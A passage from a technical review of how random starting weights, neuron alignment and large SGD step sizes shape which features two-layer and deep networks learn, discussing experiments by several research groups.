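Averaging might also help by cancelling random errors. Allen-Zhu and Li argue against this because accuracy hardly varies between networks, with a standard deviation of 0.35 percentage points for ResNet-34-2. This argument is weak, because networks can be equally accurate and still make quite different mistakes. If each network independently misclassified a random 23% of the 10,000 test images in CIFAR-100, the standard deviation would still be only about 0.4 points.

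The lack of a consistent gain on Gaussian-like data, described earlier, is better evidence because accuracy varied more between networks there, by 0.5 to 1 point. In another experiment, Allen-Zhu and Li trained new networks on only an eighth of the channels (separate feature maps) from an intermediate layer of a trained ResNet. In one version, the accuracy of single networks fell from 78.5% to 74.9%, while the accuracy of their average fell only from 81.8% to 81.7%. This suggests that the images contain several features that each suffice, and that the networks together recover them.

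None of these experiments shows that starting overlaps determine which features a network learns. SGD processes the examples in random order, and that order could determine the features instead. To separate the two effects, one could train several networks from the same starting weights, each with a different order of examples.

### Starting weights and final sizes

Pinson's CIFAR-10 experiment, described earlier for small starting weights, links neurons' early alignment to their final size more directly. The task was to separate greyscale images of aeroplanes and cats from images of cars and birds. Pinson repeated the experiment with a more conventional standard deviation of 0.01 for the starting weights, first with the same 200 images and then with 2,000. Neurons that were better aligned early in training still tended to end up larger, but the exponential relation between alignment and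 size was less distinct, especially with 2,000 images.

These results support the claim that a head start matters. They fit less well with the claim that most neurons stay near their starting values, since even the most favourable run needed 150 distinct neurons for a two-class task. Pinson also explains why early measurements cannot identify every winner. Some groups of neurons grow more slowly, so early pruning may remove a group that the task needs. The target directions also shift once the loss falls, after which a neuron with a poor start may catch up.

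Tsikouras and colleagues tested for dependence on the random seed using the linear target, whose feature is known. They had proved that every neuron aligns and grows for this target. They trained networks of 4, 16 and 64 neurons on 20-dimensional inputs, with 20 runs per width. In all 60 runs, the neurons aligned before the network fitted the target.

They also predicted each neuron's share of the output. Among neurons that end up pointing the same way, the share is proportional to the square of

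|a_j| + (the component of w_j along its final direction),

evaluated at the start. At every width, the correlation between the logarithms of the predicted and final shares was at least 0.948, and the median error was at most about 9%. If the two layers start balanced, a neuron with a starting cosine of 0.22 (one standard deviation in 20 dimensions) should end with only about 2.5 times the share of a neuron that starts at −0.22.

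The random start therefore determines the final representation here, but every neuron moves far from its starting value, as the growth law predicts for q = 2.

### Directions that change while the loss is flat

Kumar (2026), in *Awakening of the Buddha*, tests whether a flat loss means that all the neurons are still near their starting values. The experiments train two-layer ReLU networks of 32 neurons in 16 dimensions on 21 targets that each depend on two directions, with 50 random starts per target and exact population gradients.

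Kumar tracks two measures alongside the loss. The first is an alignment score, which compares the target's directions with the leading eigenvectors of the matrix ∇f(x)∇f(x)ᵀ averaged over inputs. These eigenvectors are the directions along which the network's output varies most, and the score is 1 only if they span the same plane as the target's directions. The second is the error that remains after Kumar freezes the hidden neurons, rescales them to equal length and fits new output weights of limited size. This error measures how useful the neurons' current directions already are.

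One target was SiLU(x_1)x_2, where SiLU(t) = t/(1 + e^(−t)). In the first 200 steps, the directions of the first-layer weights changed almost completely. Their average alignment score rose from 0.028 to 0.986, and the refit error fell from 0.829 to 0.455. The training loss stayed near its starting value of 1 because the network's output was still tiny.

This casts some doubt on the claim that neurons stay near their starting weights, at least in direction. The neurons turn quickly because of the target's information exponent. SiLU has a nonzero average over Gaussian inputs, so the target has a linear part, which starts turning the neurons from the first step. If the target were the fourth Hermite polynomial in high dimension, the overlaps would stay small for most of the plateau, although the loss curve would look flat in both cases.

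Kumar's neurons also did not specialise in single features. Many still pointed between the x_1 and x_2 axes after the network had found the plane. For a related target with the second Hermite polynomial in place of SiLU, Kumar proves that a network has an error of at least 1/4 if its neurons' components in the plane all lie along two perpendicular axes. Alignment with individual features therefore depends on the target being a sum of single-direction functions. The alignment score does not measure this kind of specialisation. For their linear target, Tsikouras and colleagues show that the matrix underlying the score is the same for every exact fit, whether or not the neurons align with individual features.

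Kumar also proves that alignment can precede the fall in loss, for sums of single-direction functions whose Hermite expansions start at degree 3. In the theorem, the alignment score rises by at least ½ and the refit error falls by more than 0.399 during the plateau, and the training loss falls later in the same run. The experiments do not meet the theorem's conditions on width and starting scale.

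Another of Kumar's results fits the picture of competing neurons better. It concerns SwiGLU units, which multiply a linear function of the input by the SiLU of another linear function. When the weights start at size ε, the neurons at first evolve almost independently, and the fastest-growing one comes to dominate the leading direction of the output. The theorem guarantees alignment at a time that grows like 1/ε if the target has a linear or quadratic part, and like 1/ε² if its lowest-degree part is cubic. These rates match the escape-time formula for q = 3 and q = 4.

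### Sparsity from large steps

Large step sizes can also produce sparse features, even without small starting weights. Andriushchenko, Varre and colleagues (2023), in *SGD with Large Step Sizes Learns Sparse Features*, attribute this to the noise in SGD. A step on a single example is equivalent to a full-batch step with random, mean-zero errors added to the labels. The variance of these errors is proportional to the training loss, so with small steps the noise fades as the loss falls. With large steps, the weights jump back and forth across a valley and the loss stays roughly constant, so the noise persists.

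In a ReLU network, the noise in a neuron's input weights is proportional to its output weight, and the noise in its output weight is proportional to its activation. The noise therefore acts somewhat like repeatedly multiplying the neuron's size by random factors. Such factors shrink a typical value even if they average 1. For example, a 10% increase and a 10% decrease together leave 99% of the original value, and 500 such pairs leave less than 1%. The gradient rebuilds the neurons that the network needs to fit the data, while the others shrink or stop responding to most inputs. Earlier work had proved this kind of sparsifying effect for diagonal linear networks, and Andriushchenko and colleagues conjecture that it extends to other networks.

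Andriushchenko and colleagues tested the conjecture by measuring the fraction of activations in a layer that were distinct and nonzero, counting strongly correlated neurons as one. Near the output of DenseNet, a deep image classifier, this fraction was typically 50% to 60% after training with small steps and 10% to 20% with large ones. In the basic setting on CIFAR-100, the test error was 60% with small steps and 35% with large ones. They leave open whether the sparser features caused the lower error.

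In a two-layer ReLU network of 100 neurons trained on 12 one-dimensional points, a longer period of large steps gave a simpler function with fewer bends. The change came from activations that fell to zero while the weights did not, so a plot of neuron lengths would not have shown it. In diagonal linear networks, SGD with small steps did not produce the effect, and full-batch gradient descent with large steps did not generally find the sparsest solution. This suggests that both the noise and the large steps are necessary.

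Later work supports part of this account. Huang and colleagues' 2025 theorem on label noise gradient descent, described earlier, also relies on fresh label errors to keep memorised noise small. However, their training method adds these errors to the labels directly, so the theorem does not show that large steps produce them.

Changing the step size should affect the two routes to sparsity differently. If a head start determines which neurons remain active, smaller steps should make the outcome follow the starting overlaps more closely. If noise removes the unneeded neurons, smaller steps should leave more neurons active. To distinguish the two, one can vary the step size at a fixed starting scale and check whether the starting overlaps predict which neurons remain.

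### How far the tests reach

The tests on known features described here all use two-layer networks, mostly with Gaussian inputs and very small starting weights. The experiments on deep image networks use realistic data, but the true features are unknown, so researchers measure accuracy or activations instead of individual neurons' overlaps with those features.

Ordinary training differs from the theory in several ways. Real features often appear together, and their directions need not be perpendicular. In a deep network, the inputs to a later layer change as the earlier layers train, so a feature may not have a fixed direction there. Practitioners also seldom start from very small weights. Andriushchenko and colleagues point out that such weights make gradients nearly vanish, especially in deep networks, which slows training.

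A harder simulation would keep the features known and relax these conditions one at a time. It could first use a dictionary whose features overlap and often occur together, then add a third layer, then raise the starting scale to its usual value. The recorded overlaps would show after which change the starting weights stop predicting the winners.
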